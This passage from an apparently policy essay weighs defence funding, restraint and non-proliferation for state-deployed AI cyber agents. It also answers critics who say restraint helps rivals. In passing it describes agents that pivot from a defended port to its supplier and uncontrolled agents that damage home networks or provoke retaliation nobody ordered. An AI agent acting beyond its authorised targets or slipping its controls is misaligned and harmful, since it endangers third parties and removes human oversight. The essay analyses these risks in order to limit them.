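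Dubber and Lazar concede that this is old advice that many organisations have not followed, partly because of the cost. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that hospitals and small utilities often lack the money and staff, and call for targeted support. Protecting only the obvious target could make things worse for others, because an agent that can't get into a well-defended port may try the port's supplier instead. Governments should therefore help pay for defences at shared suppliers and for backups at the organisations that depend on them.

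Defence deserves the most public money because it works without the attacker's cooperation. Restraint is the most useful step for a state that intends to use these agents anyway, and several parts of it cost little. Non-proliferation can allow more time for both. A general ban looks the least promising, although an agreement on protected targets is worth pursuing.

### Whether restraint helps rivals

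Critics of restraint argue that states that wait for tests and approvals will fall behind rivals that don't. An enemy might repair a flaw during a month of testing, and a short kill-switch timer might expose an otherwise unnoticed agent. If only careful states followed the rules, the most dangerous agents would belong to states that ignored them. Just Security partly agrees and expects America's adversaries to use AI for cyberattacks whatever the United States does.

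The Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilian resources for defence 16 days after the American memorandum, the law's first revision since 2010. The timing does not show that the memorandum caused the revision. But if each government treats the other's measures as a reason to move faster, both may have less time to test their AI agents.

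The main reply is that an uncontrolled agent also endangers the state that launched it. It can damage networks at home, give an enemy a copy to study, or provoke retaliation for something the government never ordered. An easily detected break-in at the supplier could also expose the access State A had spent months gaining at the port. Limits such as a precise target list, secure weights and tests on the modified model therefore serve State A's own military interests.

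This reply is less convincing for an isolated state with little to lose from damage to shared software or from further sanctions. It is also weaker for limits that mainly protect third parties, such as a short renewal period or a duty to warn foreign hospitals. These limits can put an operator at a disadvantage, so a government that adopts them has to accept giving up some operations.
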